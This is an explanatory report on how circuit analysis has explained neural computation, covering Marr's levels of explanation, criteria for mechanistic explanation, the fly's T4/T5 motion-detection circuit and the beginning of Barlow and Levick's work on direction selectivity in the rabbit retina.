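# When Circuit Analysis Explained Function: Successes in Small-Circuit and Sensory Neuroscience

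## What it means to explain a circuit from its parts

Circuit neuroscience tries to explain what an animal can do by working out which neurons take part, how they connect, and why that arrangement produces the behaviour. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out a computation, such as detecting which way an image is moving. Nobody can yet explain most circuits in most brains this way, but for a small number, researchers can follow the computation step by step and name the cells responsible for each step.

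This report covers six of those circuits: motion detection in the fly, direction selectivity in the retina, sound localization in the barn owl, jamming avoidance in electric fish (which keeps one fish's electric signals from interfering with another's), the detection of approaching objects in the locust, and the fly's sense of its own heading.

### Neurons, synapses and the tools for studying them

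A neuron is a cell specialised for electrical signalling. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, the membrane potential, which rests at roughly −70 millivolts. Inputs from other cells raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, typically around −50 millivolts according to ROTEL's *Neurons*, an open textbook chapter, the cell fires a spike, which is a brief, all-or-nothing pulse that travels down its output fibre. Some neurons, such as photoreceptors in the eye, do not spike but pass on a smoothly varying voltage.

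Neurons influence one another at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter that opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Excitation moves the receiving cell towards its threshold for firing a spike, and inhibition moves it away. A single excitatory input is rarely large enough to trigger a spike, as Introduction to Neuroscience's *Postsynaptic Potentials* points out, so a neuron's response depends on how its inputs add up, cancel or coincide in time. Combining inputs in this way allows a circuit to compute. Some pairs of neurons also have electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from cell to cell.

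A sensory neuron's receptive field is the region of space, such as a patch of the visual scene, where a stimulus changes the neuron's activity. The term often also covers the kind of stimulus that has this effect. A cell type is a class of neurons that share shape, connections and responses. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a map of much of the fruit fly's brain, sorts neurons into types by shape and connections, on the presumption that cells of one type play similar roles. The boundaries between types are still partly a matter of judgement, but sorting is useful because it makes the problem smaller. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, give about 9,000 types for the roughly 140,000 neurons of the fly brain.

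A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. Researchers slice the tissue very thinly, image every slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron through the slices. People then correct the software's mistakes. Researchers mapped the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes a map of a whole female fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. A map of a male fly followed in September 2026 and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that this map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest so far by number of neurons.

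A connectome is a static map of one dead animal's wiring, so researchers need other tools to measure activity. An electrode in or beside a neuron records its electrical signals with very fine timing, but usually from few cells at once. Calcium imaging covers many more. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside an active cell, then film the glow through a microscope, but the glow lags behind the spikes and blurs them together. Neither method shows what a cell contributes, since a neuron can be active during a behaviour without helping to cause it. To test a cell's contribution, researchers silence it, by killing it with a laser or switching it off with genetic tools, light or drugs, and see what changes. They can also activate single cells with light while imaging how others respond, which gives a measure of "causal connectivity" between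 neurons, according to the Simons Foundation (2022).

### Marr's three levels

Someone could have all these measurements and still not know what a circuit is for. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. We need aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers. He proposed separating three levels of explanation and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

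The top level is the computational theory, which specifies what the device computes and why that computation suits the task. A cash register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr noted that these conditions define addition mathematically, so a machine that multiplied the prices would be wrong for the job however well it worked.

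The middle level is the algorithm and the way the device represents its inputs and outputs. A register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be gears or transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm as the register, and two registers can use different algorithms and print the same bill. Because the levels are only loosely related, Marr urged extreme caution in inferring an algorithm from recordings of neurons, particularly before anyone knows what information the system needs.

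The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed in 1972 that a description of what single nerve cells do, and of how they respond to one another, is enough to understand the function of the nervous system. In a reply reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *David Marr*, Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, but objected that Barlow's proposal leaves out the computational theory, which gives the reason for what the cells do.

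Knowing what a circuit might usefully compute does not establish whether it computes that, or how. Marr himself had once proposed how neurons in the retina might carry out a clearly stated computation from a theory of colour vision. By 1982 he no longer thought the analysis correct, either for colour vision or for the retina.

### Two senses of "bottom-up"

Neuroscientists often call an explanation bottom-up when it starts with cells and works up to behaviour. The term covers two achievements, one much harder than the other.

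Recovery from parts alone means working out what a circuit computes from its wiring and activity, without already knowing its function. Completion from parts means showing how known cells and synapses carry out a computation already identified from behaviour or theory. In Marr's terms, recovery has to infer the computational theory from the hardware, whereas completion starts with the theory, and often a candidate algorithm, and finds the hardware. The finished accounts can read the same, and only the order in which theory and wiring were found distinguishes them.

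A pocket calculator illustrates the gap. Suppose an engineer opens one knowing that it adds, and can trace every wire and measure every voltage. She also knows, as Marr mentions in passing, that pocket calculators generally work directly in decimal, so she looks for decimal digits. She keys in 7 + 5 and finds groups of four wires, each holding one digit in binary code: 0111 for seven and 0101 for five. One circuit adds them to get 1100, binary for twelve. Twelve is too big for a group meant to hold a single decimal digit, so a second, smaller circuit detects any result above nine and adds 0110, or six. This gives 1 0010, a carry of 1 into the tens column and a 2 in the units.

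The circuit adds six to skip the six patterns that the digits don't use, since four wires have sixteen possible patterns and there are only ten decimal digits. An engineer who knows that the machine does decimal addition can work this out quickly, which completes her explanation of the circuit from its parts.

Suppose an engineer who has never seen a calculator is given the same wiring and voltages, but not the keys and display, whose labels would reveal the function. He can describe the small correcting circuit exactly, and he can simulate the whole chip and predict every voltage in it. But to conclude that the chip adds, he has to decide which voltage patterns stand for which numbers, and the wiring does not settle that. For example, a component whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means 1, but "or" if low voltage means 1. He might still succeed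 by recognising a textbook adder, but then he is relying on a theory of adders that he already had. This problem also arises in practice. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts how standard neuroscience analyses failed to recover the workings of a real microprocessor whose wiring was fully known.

Biologists usually start with more hints about function than the second engineer had. A neuron two synapses behind the eye, for example, probably has something to do with vision. Recovery therefore comes in degrees, depending on how much the researchers knew at the start. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a simulation of fly taste that researchers built from the connectome and software predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron uses. The simulation produced activity in neurons known to help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in response to sugar. Silencing those neurons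 in living flies blocked the behaviour. The wiring contributed to this result, but the researchers already knew that sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis, so the result is much nearer to completion than to recovery.

### Four tests of an explanation

Whichever way researchers reach an explanation, it has to meet the same standard. Four tests make that standard explicit:

1. Assignment: each step of the algorithm belongs to particular cells or synapses.
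2. Prediction: the account gives the size and timing of responses, including responses to stimuli that nobody used in building it.
3. Intervention: silencing, activating or altering a part has the effect that the account predicts.
4. Exclusion: the evidence rules out rival mechanisms that would give the same output.

The assignment test has a precedent in philosophy. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argued that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the underlying mechanism. Other philosophers think this is too strict. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, defends "minimal" models, which explain why physically different systems behave alike by leaving out the details in which they differ. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal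 models and canonical neural computations*, likewise distinguishes computational explanation from a description of mechanism. They may well be right about explanation in general. But the claim about the six circuits is the narrower one that somebody has explained a computation by the circuit's parts, and a model whose elements are not assigned to those parts cannot support it.

Models often predict a system's behavior without assigning roles to its parts, and their predictions can be very good. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately reproduced the nerve impulse, before anyone knew what in the membrane let the current through. They did not regard the equations as an account of the mechanism, which came later with the discovery of the membrane's ion channels.

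An intervention needs a specific predicted effect to show what a part does, because almost any damage stops a machine. Removing the calculator's battery stops it from adding, even though the battery does no arithmetic. If the carry wire between the units and the tens is cut instead, 2 + 3 still gives 5, but 7 + 5 gives 2. An engineer who predicted that pattern of errors has good evidence about what the wire does. Many silencing experiments in neuroscience are more like removing the battery than cutting the carry wire, so it helps to check which kind a study reports.

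Exclusion is the hardest test to pass. A calculator that looks up the hundred possible sums of two digits in a table gives the same answers as one that computes them. Marr advised pushing a system to its limits or depriving it of information, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. He and Tomaso Poggio replaced their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, largely because of such evidence from human perception, but kept the same computational theory. Exclusion is also difficult in nervous systems because of degeneracy, meaning that different circuits or parameter settings can produce the same function. In one simulated network of five neurons, changing any one of three sets of synapses switched the central cell from one rhythm to another, so a recording of that cell alone would not reveal which set had changed.

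### Why a complete parts list is not enough

A connectome helps most with assignment, but even there it only supplies candidates. *ApproxBrain* (2026) notes that a wiring diagram shows which connections exist, but not which neurons suffice for a given computation. In the worm, the touch-sensing neurons in the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. When researchers killed cells with a laser to see which ones the worm needs to escape a touch on the tail, only one of those 11 classes was essential, and it shares just four of the synapses. Anyone ranking the connections by number of synapses would have chosen the wrong cells. The fly's wiring is so dense that knowing two cells are linked by some path rules out very little. Yin and Cardona report that about 80% of its cell types connect to one another within five synaptic steps.

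Prediction requires information that electron microscopy does not provide, such as how fast a synapse acts, which ion channels a cell has, and which neuromodulators (chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and change how neurons respond) are present at a given moment. The fly maps also lack electrical synapses, and researchers have to infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from its predicted neurotransmitter. These gaps matter in practice. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier compared simulations based on the connectome with recordings from the fly's visual system, The Transmitter reports. The simulations were largely right about whether a cell responds more to light or dark spots. But many were built on the assumption that larger neurons respond to proportionally larger patches of the scene, which the recordings did not support. Cell types that shared some connections also did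 not necessarily respond alike.

Intervention and exclusion require experiments on a working circuit. A map of the circuit cannot replace those experiments, but it can save years in choosing which ones to run.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Linking structure and function* (2025) argues that fly connectomes can already be used to predict function from structure. The taste result partly supports this, but John Tuthill, who used a similar approach to identify a circuit that seems to control walking, told The Transmitter that most published models had predicted simple functions that recordings had already revealed.

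Yin and Cardona's own project gives some idea of how many cell types have been catalogued but not explained. Their automated search of the literature matched known functions to only 411 of the roughly 9,000 cell types. That is an undercount, since they could download only 1,966 of the 3,665 papers they judged relevant, but no plausible correction would close the gap. They then had a large language model guess each cell type's function from its wiring and the known functions of other types, and compared the guesses with the literature. When they removed the known functions and disguised the names of the other cells, but kept the wiring, the match got worse for 77% of the types they checked. When they restored the functions and disguised every name, the guesses were nearly as good as before. Much of the model's answer therefore came from what experimenters had already learned about the other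 cells.

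## Delay-and-compare motion detection in the fly

A photoreceptor in a fly's eye responds to light from one small patch of the scene. When a bar crosses that patch, the cell's voltage changes in the same way whether the bar is moving left or right, so no later cell can recover the direction from that signal alone. Detecting direction requires at least two photoreceptors that receive light from neighbouring points, and a way to determine which point the bar reached first.

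Flies constantly use the direction of visual motion, most obviously to hold a course. If the whole scene slides to the right across a fly's eyes, the fly has most likely turned left, so it turns right to compensate. This reflex, called the optomotor response, let biologists study an insect's motion detectors through its behavior decades before anyone could record from the cells.

### A model from a beetle's turning

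The theory came from experiments on a weevil, *Chlorophanus*. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt held the beetle by its back and gave it a lightweight globe to walk on, made of paths that forked repeatedly in a Y shape. The globe rolled under its feet while the beetle stayed in place. At each fork the beetle had to go left or right, and the proportion of left to right choices measured how strongly it tended to turn.

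Hassenstein and Reichardt then changed the brightness at two neighbouring points, one shortly after the other. The beetle turned in the direction of the sequence if both points brightened or both darkened, and in the opposite direction if one brightened and the other darkened. The response followed the sign rule for multiplication, in which like signs give a positive result and unlike signs a negative one. In 1956 they published a model whose central step was multiplication. According to Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, the model accounted for the beetle's behaviour quantitatively.

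The model has two inputs, A on the left and B on the right. It delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the undelayed signal from B. For example, the delay might be 50 milliseconds, and a bright spot might take 50 milliseconds to pass between the inputs. If the spot moves right, A's delayed signal arrives just as B responds, and the product is large. If the spot moves left, B responds first and A's delayed signal arrives 100 milliseconds later, after B's response has ended, so the product is zero. The signals have to be combined nonlinearly, because if they were added, the total over time would be the same in both directions.

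This half of the detector can respond even when nothing moves. If the lights come up everywhere and stay up, both signals rise and their product is positive. The full model therefore has a mirror-image half, which delays B and multiplies it by A, and it subtracts the second product from the first. A change that reaches both points together gives equal products, which cancel. Rightward motion gives a positive output, and leftward motion gives a negative output of equal size.

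Nothing in this scheme refers to neurons. In Marr's terms it is an algorithm, and its authors inferred it from behaviour.

### Odd predictions that came out right

The model is easy to analyse for a pattern of stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Let λ be the wavelength, the angle from one bright stripe to the next, and let the stripes move at speed v. Then v/λ cycles pass each point every second, and the angular frequency is ω = 2πv/λ. If the directions of the two inputs differ by an angle Δφ, they receive the same wave with a phase difference of 2πΔφ/λ.

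For the delay, the model uses a low-pass filter, whose output follows its input sluggishly. Its time constant τ is the time it needs to cover about 63% of a sudden change. Such a filter shrinks a wave by a factor of 1/√(1 + ω²τ²) and shifts it by a phase angle whose sine is ωτ/√(1 + ω²τ²). Multiplying the signals, averaging over time and subtracting the two halves leaves a response proportional to

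C² × [ωτ / (1 + ω²τ²)] × sin(2πΔφ/λ)

where C is the contrast of the stripes. The contrast is squared because both of the multiplied signals scale with it, and the average brightness drops out in the subtraction. Urca and Lehmann (2026), in *Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips*, use the same expression for speed and wavelength with an extra term for the blur of the lenses, while *Contrast-Independent Biologically Inspired Motion Detection* gives a version with a second filter.

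The middle term is largest when ωτ = 1, so the best frequency is 1/(2πτ). With τ = 50 milliseconds, that is about 3.2 cycles per second, whatever the wavelength. The best speed is this frequency times the wavelength, or about 95° per second for stripes 30° apart and 191° per second for stripes 60° apart. Speeding up a pattern from 95° to 191° per second should therefore weaken the response to the narrower stripes by a fifth and strengthen the response to the wider ones by a quarter, whereas a device that measured speed would show neither change.

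The last term can also reverse the sign of the output. The spacing Δφ in a fruit fly's eye is roughly 5°, so stripes 8° apart give a phase difference of five-eighths of a cycle, or 225°, whose sine is about −0.7. The output then has the wrong sign, and the animal should turn against the motion, because a wave that arrives at B five-eighths of a cycle late looks exactly like one that arrived three-eighths of a cycle early. Wagon wheels seem to spin backwards in films for the same reason.

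Almost any scheme for detecting motion predicts that an insect will turn with a moving pattern, so this behaviour is weak evidence for any particular scheme. The delay-and-compare model also predicts that the speed producing the strongest response will double when the stripes are twice as wide, and that the insect will turn the opposite way when the stripes are fine enough. These results would be surprising unless the insect used something like this mechanism. *How Flies See Motion* (Borst and Groschner, 2023) reports that researchers tested many such predictions on flies' behaviour and on large motion-sensitive neurons in their brains, varying frequency and contrast, and found close quantitative agreement. This agreement persuaded the researchers that delay, multiplication and subtraction must each have a counterpart in the fly's brain.

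Urca and Lehmann provide a recent example from thrips, insects about a millimetre long with only about 60 facets in each eye, set some 18° apart. They let thrips walk freely inside a rotating striped drum and measured how fast the insects circled. The thrips circled fastest at stripe speeds of about 150°, 215°, 296° and 419° per second for wavelengths of 45°, 60°, 90° and 120°. Dividing each speed by its wavelength always gives between 3.3 and 3.6 cycles per second. The formula then implies a time constant of about 45 milliseconds, close to the 41 they got by fitting the whole curve, although values from 36 to 50 fitted nearly as well. Stripes between 6° and 26° apart, where the model's output swings up and down, produced the smallest responses, so the experiment tests the frequency prediction better than the reversal.

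The reverse-phi illusion provides another test of the 1956 model. If a pattern steps to the right and swaps black for white at every step, a detector that multiplies signed signals combines a positive with a negative and signals leftward motion. People see the reversed motion, and the fly's motion-sensitive neurons also respond in reverse. For years researchers took this as evidence that the fly multiplies brightening signals with darkening ones, as the model does. That interpretation is now disputed. Borst and colleagues describe simulations and blocking experiments in which the reversal arises without this multiplication, from slow, sustained parts of the input signals. They also report contrary recordings, in which the fly's local motion detectors did respond to pairs of brightening and darkening signals, but with a positive signal where a multiplier would give a negative one. So although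 the model correctly predicted the reversal, the reversal is poor evidence of how the circuit is wired.

Such behavioural tests supported a family of algorithms, and choosing among them required studying the cells. In the Barlow–Levick model, devised for the rabbit's retina, a delayed signal suppresses the response to motion in the unwanted direction instead of boosting the response to motion in the preferred one. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, point out that the suppressing and boosting models make identical predictions for smoothly moving stripes.

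### Finding the cells

A fruit fly has about 750 facets in each eye. The four layers of neural tissue behind them, the lamina, medulla, lobula and lobula plate, are each built from repeated columns, one per facet, so neighbouring columns handle neighbouring points in the scene. In the 1970s researchers found large neurons in the lobula plate, the tangential cells, whose voltage rises for motion in one direction and falls for motion in the opposite direction, as the output of the subtraction should. But each tangential cell pools signals from hundreds of columns, so the detectors themselves had to be somewhere between the eye and the tangential cells.

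Anatomists had drawn most of the candidate cells long before, but the cells were too small to record from. Work stalled until geneticists learned to restrict calcium imaging and silencing to a single cell type in the fruit fly.

Experiments with these tools first showed that the fly computes motion in two pathways, an ON pathway for brightening and an OFF pathway for darkening, a division that the 1956 model lacks. Blocking a lamina cell type called L1 reduced the tangential cells' responses to moving bright edges, and blocking its neighbour L2 reduced their responses to moving dark edges.

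Each pathway leads to one class of small neuron, T4 for ON and T5 for OFF. Every column has four subtypes of each class, one for each preferred direction of motion: front to back, back to front, up and down. Calcium imaging in 2013 showed these preferences directly. According to Haag and colleagues, the medulla neurons that feed T4 and T5 have no preferred direction, so direction selectivity first appears in T4 and T5.

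Silencing experiments support this. Borst and Groschner report that blocking both T4 and T5 eliminated all of the tangential cells' responses to motion. The flies no longer turned with a moving scene, adjusted their walking speed to it, or made their usual landing and avoidance responses to approaching objects. In free flight they steered about as straight as normal flies do in the dark. These results alone don't show what T4 and T5 do, since blocking the photoreceptors would also abolish these responses. Blocking one class at a time is more informative because it causes a selective error, as cutting a carry wire in a calculator would. Without T4, flies and their tangential cells stopped responding to moving bright edges but still responded to dark ones, and without T5 the reverse happened.

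Dedicated cells perform the subtraction, and researchers predicted their existence before finding them. A tangential cell's voltage falls when motion runs opposite to its preferred direction. Blocking T4 and T5 abolished these falls as well as the rises in voltage, which was evidence against a separate set of inhibitory motion detectors. Activating T4 and T5 with light also produced a quick excitation in the tangential cells, followed by a slower inhibition. T4 and T5 therefore had to drive an intermediate inhibitory cell. Their output fibres end in four layers of the lobula plate, one per direction, with opposite directions in adjacent layers, so the missing cell had to span two adjacent layers.

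Researchers found such cells and named them lobula plate intrinsic, or LPi, neurons. Each LPi neuron receives excitation from T4 and T5 cells in one layer and inhibits the tangential cells in the next. When experimenters silenced LPi neurons that inhibit downward-preferring tangential cells, upward motion no longer lowered those cells' voltage, but downward motion still raised it as before. This matches a subtraction of upward from downward signals in which the upward signal has been removed.

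### The order of inputs on a T4 cell

The delay and the multiplication both had to involve T4's inputs, and a connectome was essential here, though it was misleading at first. An early reconstruction suggested that the two arms of the detector were Mi1 and Tm3, medulla cells that provide most of T4's input synapses. Their inputs seemed slightly offset in space, and in about 70% of cases the offset aligned with the T4 cell's preferred direction.

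Mi1 lags Tm3 by only about 15 milliseconds, which is too short to fit T4's tuning. T4 responds best at about one cycle per second, for which the 1956 formula requires a time constant of about 160 milliseconds. Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection*, mapped the cells again with better microscopy and could not reproduce the spatial offset, though they could not rule it out because too many of their Tm3 cells extended beyond the imaged block. They did find many synapses that the earlier map had missed, mostly at the edges of T4's dendrite, the branching part of the cell that receives inputs. These synapses came from cell types that provide fewer inputs, and were arranged in a strict order.

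For a T4 cell that prefers rightward motion, the arrangement is as follows.

| Column | Place on the dendrite | Input cells | Transmitter | Effect on T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Tips | Mi9 | Glutamate | Inhibits, most strongly in the dark |
| Centre | Middle | Mi1, Tm3 | Acetylcholine | Excites when light increases |
| Right | Base | Mi4, C3, CT1 | GABA | Inhibits when light increases |

A cell that prefers leftward motion has the same inputs in mirror image, and in cells that prefer upward or downward motion the row of inputs runs vertically. In every case the dendrite tips point towards the side from which preferred motion arrives. Mi1 and Tm3, which supply about half of T4's synapses, are fast. The main flanking cells, Mi9 and Mi4, are slow and supply about 13% and 6%.

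Glutamate excites many neurons, but its effect on T4 depends on the receptor. One glutamate receptor, GluClα, is inhibitory because it lets chloride through when glutamate opens it. In *Conditional protein tagging methods reveal highly specific subcellular distribution of ion channels*, Fendl, Vieira and Borst (2020) attached a fluorescent label to GluClα and found it mostly at the tips of T4's dendrites, in about 20 clusters per cell. The connectome shows about 23 synapses from Mi9 onto each T4 cell, also at the tips.

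A bright edge moving right first reaches the left column, where Mi9 has been inhibiting T4 in the dark. This inhibition slowly fades. When the edge reaches the centre, Mi1 and Tm3 excite T4, which is no longer inhibited. By the time Mi4 and C3 respond on the right, the excitation has already taken effect. An edge moving left reaches Mi4 and C3 first. Their slow inhibition is still active when the excitation arrives, and Mi9 is still inhibiting T4 as well.

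This arrangement includes a boost for one direction and a veto against the other, and Haag and colleagues tested for both. They flashed a spot of light onto one column and then the next, and compared T4's response to the sequence with the sum of its responses to each flash alone. On the side where preferred motion enters, sequences in the preferred direction gave a response larger than the sum. On the opposite side, sequences in the null direction gave a smaller one. All four subtypes of T4 and all four of T5 behaved this way. Earlier studies had disagreed. One concluded that the boost was the dominant mechanism in T4 and T5, and another that T5 uses both.

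A developmental experiment supports the idea that the dendrite's orientation determines a cell's preferred direction. Borst and Groschner describe a gene, *grain*, that is normally active only in the T4 subtypes for back-to-front and upward motion. When researchers activated it in all T4 cells, only those two subtypes appeared, with their usual dendrite orientations and responses. Removing the gene left only the other two subtypes.

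### How a single cell multiplies

Neurons have no obvious way to multiply. When two excitatory inputs arrive together at a patch of membrane without voltage-sensitive channels to amplify them, the response is smaller than the sum of the responses to each input alone. In *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision*, Borst (2018) showed that the same patch can respond with more than the sum if one input excites it while the other removes inhibition.

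A simplified cell shows why. Conductance measures how easily current flows through open channels. Let the cell have a constant leak conductance of 1, and let excitation pull its voltage towards a level 60 millivolts above rest. Suppose that inhibition pulls towards the resting voltage itself. It then adds nothing to the response but gives current another way out, which is shunting inhibition. The steady response is

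V = 60 mV × excitation / (excitation + inhibition + 1)

With an excitation of 1 and an inhibition of 3, the response is 60 × 1/5, or 12 millivolts. If the inhibition falls to 0, the response rises to 60 × 1/2, or 30 millivolts. Without excitation, the response is zero in both cases. Removing inhibition therefore has no effect by itself, but it multiplies the effect of any excitation that coincides with it, here by 2.5. The operation only resembles multiplication, because the factor varies with the excitation and approaches 4 when the excitation is very weak. Two excitations combine less effectively, since one alone gives 30 millivolts and both together give 40, well below their sum of 60.

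Borst also simulated the detector with all three groups of inputs. It hardly responded to null-direction motion at any speed he tried, but it responded noticeably when he removed the inputs on either flank.

In 2018 this was a proposal based on anatomy and other people's recordings. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, tested it in living flies by recording the voltage of T4 cells and of the five main input types named above other than CT1. Mi9 was indeed active in the dark and silent in the light. Puffing glutamate onto T4's dendrites lowered the cell's voltage by only 3.7 millivolts but cut its electrical resistance by a quarter, as expected of a shunt. They put the recorded input voltages into an equation like the one above, with a separate term for each input, and it reproduced T4's responses to bright and dark edges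 moving in either direction.

That fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the equation had twelve adjustable numbers. A separate measurement is more convincing. If inhibition lifts just before excitation arrives, T4's resistance should rise briefly, since fewer channels are open. Groschner and colleagues measured the resistance while edges crossed the fly's view. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value and peaked before the voltage did. Bright edges moving the other way, and dark edges moving in either direction, produced no such rise.

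They also removed the proposed mechanism by genetically stopping T4 cells from making the GluClα channel. The cells' resting voltage rose by about 12 millivolts, and their resistance in the dark was already as high as the peak in normal cells, so they were stuck in the excitable state. Their tuning also became broader. The response to an edge moving 60° away from the preferred direction was 90% of the maximum, compared with 73% in normal cells. The cells kept some directional preference, which makes sense because their GABA inputs were intact. Removing a different glutamate receptor, which T4 barely uses, changed nothing.

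Flies with the same deficiency in T4 and T5 turned too strongly in response to moving bright edges, but normally in response to dark ones. This suggests that the fault is in T4's dendrites. Both classes have GluClα on their output fibres, but only T4 has it on its dendrites, so a fault in the outputs should have affected responses to dark edges too. When the flies could control the position of a dark bar by walking, they did no better than chance at keeping it in front of them.

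### How the fly differs from the 1956 model

Borst and Groschner conclude that researchers have identified the filtering, the multiplication and the subtraction, at least in the ON pathway. However, T4 differs from each half of the original detector, which has two arms, one delayed and one not. T4 has three, with a slow flank on either side of a fast centre, and combines Hassenstein and Reichardt's multiplication with Barlow and Levick's veto.

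The fly also subtracts more efficiently than the model, in which every detector computes motion in both directions and takes the difference locally. In the fly, each direction has one set of T4 and T5 cells. These cells excite the tangential cells in their own layer and, through LPi neurons, inhibit those in the adjacent layer. Each tangential cell then does the subtraction on its dendrite as it pools signals from across the scene.

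Subtraction may also do a different job in the fly than in Hassenstein and Reichardt's model. Their half-detectors were poor at telling directions apart and needed subtraction to improve, but T4 and T5 cells are already strongly direction-selective. When researchers silenced LPi neurons, tangential cells that normally respond to a scene sliding in one direction also responded to an expanding scene, in which opposite motions should cancel. In the fly, subtraction seems to matter most for recognising these large patterns, which indicate how the animal is moving.

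Some of the circuit is still unexplained. The delay comes from slow cells, but cells with almost identical shapes can be fast or slow, and differences in their ion channels seem to explain only part of this. T4 also has more kinds of input than three arms require. Mi1 and Tm3 matter at different speeds, but the results of silencing an input cell are hard to interpret because the input cells connect with one another, so silencing one alters the signals of the rest. Medulla cells also adjust their sensitivity to the prevailing contrast, so the fly's responses need not keep rising with the square of contrast as the basic formula's output does.

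The explanation has a larger gap for T5. Its inputs are in a similar order, with the slow cell Tm9 at the tips, the faster Tm1, Tm2 and Tm4 in the middle, and inhibition from CT1 at the base, which accounts for the veto. But Tm9 excites T5 and, like the central inputs, responds to darkening, so there is no inhibition to lift on the preferred side. Borst and Groschner therefore rule out T4's mechanism for T5. Two excitatory inputs on a simple membrane should produce a response smaller than the sum of their separate effects, yet Haag and colleagues saw a larger one. They measured calcium, which does not rise in proportion to voltage, so part of the boost may arise in the conversion from voltage to calcium. The algorithm is well supported for T5, but nobody has yet shown how the cell produces this boost.

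*Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (Zhao, Gruntman and colleagues, 2025) examines how an individual detector relates to the scene. T4's four preferred directions are at right angles near the middle of the eye, but they cannot stay at right angles everywhere on its curved surface. Recordings from H2, a large cell that collects signals from the back-to-front detectors, showed that its preferred direction tilts downwards in the upper front part of the view. Either T4 cells there sample their columns differently, or the columns' viewing directions are arranged differently.

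To find out which, they reconstructed nearly 300 T4 cells from a whole fly brain and scanned fly heads with X-rays to measure where each facet points. The T4 cells were arranged in nearly the same way everywhere, each covering about seven columns and lining up with the grid. The grid of viewing directions varies, however, because the facets are unevenly spread over the eye, so most of the variation in preferred direction comes from the lenses. In the 1956 formula, the angle between the two inputs is a single number, Δφ, but in a real eye both its size and its direction depend on where the detector is.

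At a finer scale, Samara and Borst (2025), in *Polyadic synapses introduce unique wiring architectures in T5 cells of Drosophila*, examined individual synapses onto five T5 cells. A fly synapse usually has one sending site and several receivers. The receivers often included T5 cells that prefer different directions, and the most common combination was all four T5 subtypes. A single release of transmitter can therefore reach detectors for opposite directions at once, which makes it more important where each dendrite receives its inputs. They also found that neighbours sharing a T5 cell's inhibitory input from CT1 tend to lie on one side of it, and those sharing its excitatory input on the other. They suggest that this arrangement could help the circuit compensate for changes in contrast, but nobody has tested this in a living fly.

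## Asymmetric inhibition and direction selectivity in the retina

The idea that a motion detector might work by suppressing its response to motion in the wrong direction is much older than the discovery of T4. Barlow and Levick (1965) proposed it in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina* to explain some unusual ganglion cells. (This is the Horace Barlow whose view of single neurons Marr later disputed.) Ganglion cells are the output neurons of the retina, and their fibres form the optic nerve. The shortest route to them runs from photoreceptors through bipolar cells. Horizontal cells, close to the photoreceptors, and amacrine cells, close to the ganglion cells, carry signals sideways between neighbouring routes.

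Some ganglion cells in the rabbit retina fire vigorously when a spot crosses their receptive field in one direction and stay silent when it moves back the other way. A cell's preferred direction is the same whether the spot is light or dark.

### Veto or multiplication

Barlow and Levick first ruled out some simple explanations for direction selectivity. The eye's optics could not be responsible, because two cells viewing the same place could have opposite preferred directions. A cell also responded no sooner to light on one side of its receptive field than on the other. Such a difference might have made signals from successive points arrive together for one direction of motion.

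To find out how far an edge must travel before its direction affects the response, they moved it behind a slit and narrowed the slit until the difference between directions disappeared. In ten cells this happened at widths between 0.1° and 0.4°, although a whole receptive field could be 3° or more across. The slit's position within the field mattered little. So a ganglion cell collects signals from many small detectors, perhaps a dozen or more, each of which compares two neighbouring regions, rather than comparing one side of its whole receptive field with the other.

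The preferred direction runs from one of those regions, A, to the other, B. In one scheme that Barlow and Levick considered, a gate opens only when B's signal coincides with a delayed signal from A, which is the logical counterpart of Hassenstein and Reichardt's multiplication. In the other, A has its own line to the ganglion cell, and B sends inhibition sideways to block it. An image moving from B to A triggers the inhibition first, which cancels A's excitation, while an image moving from A to B excites A before the inhibition arrives. This veto requires only that inhibition last longer than excitation, with no special delay.

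Several observations favoured the veto. A stationary spot produced spikes when it switched on or off, whereas a detector that multiplies two inputs should barely respond to such a spot. A spot moving steadily in the null direction produced no spikes, but if it paused partway, the cell fired a burst when it moved again, as if the inhibition had worn off during the pause. Null-direction motion also escaped the veto when it was very slow, increasing the cell's firing at about 0.7° per second but leaving it unchanged at about 5° per second.

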